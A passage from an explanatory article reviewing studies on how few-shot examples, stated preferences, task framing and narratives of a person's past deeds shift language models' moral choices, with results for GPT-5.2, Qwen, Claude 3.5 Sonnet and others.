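Both sets of examples may have drawn attention to group size, though the researchers didn't test this explanation. The answer in every example was the smaller group. The researchers made each group the larger one equally often, so a model that decided by size alone would save the rich half the time, and both results moved towards that figure.

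For the same reason, a rule such as "save the smaller group" can't explain why examples favouring opposite groups moved other choices in opposite directions. In those cases, the models must have learned at least which group the examples favoured.

With reasoning, GPT-5.2 responded little or not at all to examples about gender, nationality or wealth, but on handedness, examples favoring either side moved its choices by about 25 percentage points. It started close to 50–50 on handedness, gender and nationality, so the lack of a prior preference can't fully explain the difference. Its values may weigh more strongly against discrimination by gender or nationality than by handedness.

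Qwen's results need more caution because the researchers scored only its valid answers. With reasoning, Qwen gave no valid answer 61% of the time after examples that favoured the rich, compared with 15% after examples that favoured the poor.

### Following a rule and taking up a value

A model that decides "this task puts rich people first" has formed a belief about the task, which differs from coming to value rich people's lives more highly. A change in values should also affect answers to unrelated questions, but the test questions in this study closely resembled the examples, so its results can't show which of the two happened. Blandfort and colleagues describe the method as a test of choices, not a direct measurement of values.

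To predict opinions, though, a model may only need to find the right rule. It doesn't have to share Brazilian views on alcohol to report them accurately. But three examples usually fit several rules. Suppose someone saves three right-handed people over five left-handed ones, then four over six, then two over three. This person might always save the right-handed group, or might do so only when the numbers are close. The examples don't show whether they would save one right-handed person over ten left-handed ones.

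Examples had less effect when the model had to infer a value from different situations than they did in the triage task. Blandfort and colleagues also used *DailyDilemmas*, a set of everyday moral problems such as whether to play an important football match with an injury. The answers in all three examples were associated with the same value, such as courage or honesty, but didn't name it, whereas the favoured group appeared in every triage example. Telling the model which value the user preferred worked better than giving examples. The paper reports that reasoning greatly increased the effect of examples only for triage and BBQ.

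Older models showed a similar gap between examples and direct statements. *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) used 1,730 dilemmas in which two values conflict, such as truth and loyalty. In one, a woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife and must decide whether to keep his secret. The researchers recorded a model's usual choice, then prompted it to favour the other value, either by stating that preference directly or by giving examples from different areas of life that always favoured that value. The table shows how often three of the models changed their answer, in per cent.

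| Model | Stated preference | One example | Best result with more examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.1 | 13.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.8 | 11.7 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4o | 71.0 | 19.5 | 40.0 |

Yuan and colleagues tried one, five and ten examples. Going from one to five noticeably helped most models, but going from five to ten often made little difference, and Qwen2 72B fell from 28.3% to 18.7%. They attribute the gap to the model having to infer the value from the examples before it can apply it to the new case. Reasoning before answering could help with that inference.

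Even the scores with examples may overstate how well the models picked up the value. The chosen action was in the same position, first or second, in every example. If the test question listed its actions in the same order, a model could have succeeded by copying the position. Shuffling the order of the actions within the examples would have ruled this out.

The contrast between following a rule and holding a value also assumes that the model had settled values before it saw the examples. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found that a model's preferences depend on the task it is doing, even when the prompt contains no examples. Five models compared 15 countries while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. On subjective qualities such as having "better vibes", 89% of the countries' rankings changed significantly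 between at least two of these settings, compared with 51% on democracy and life expectancy. When the models made trade-offs between outcomes, such as lives saved in different regions, the implied exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

If preferences vary this much with the task, examples may be one more part of the setting that determines which preferences a model expresses, rather than something that overrides a fixed set of values. The two influences still differ, because the triage examples consistently favoured one group, while the change of task included no instruction about which country to favour.

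### A record of past deeds

Deeds unrelated to the decision at hand would better test whether past choices convey a general character. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) described a person's past behaviour and then asked a model to decide as that person. In one case, Alex has received an extra €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. Before the question, the model reads about something good, neutral or bad that Alex once did. These deeds were short narratives rather than demonstrations, so the model saw no earlier question in the same form and no label to copy.

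The researchers tested eight post-trained models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. All eight were more likely to make the most moral choice after a good deed than after a bad one. The difference ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 percentage points and was significant in five models. Good deeds generally had more effect than bad ones. In most models, a second and third good deed increased the effect.

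This looks like an inference about character, because the past deeds and the new decision were about different topics. But good deeds might make a moral choice more likely just by adding moral language to the prompt. To check, the researchers attributed the deeds to someone else. The effect shrank in four of the models, which suggests that they connected the deeds with the person deciding. In three models, however, another person's deeds still changed what "Alex" did.

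The models could also represent the past deeds without acting on them. La Cava and Tagarelli found a pattern in each model's internal activations that distinguished good histories from neutral ones. Adding this pattern while the model read a neutral history raised the chance of the moral choice by up to 17 percentage points, and in seven of the eight models it had a larger effect than describing a good deed in the prompt. In the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the pattern was stronger for the good history than for the matching neutral one in 75% of cases, yet describing the good deed raised the chance of a moral choice by less than one percentage point.
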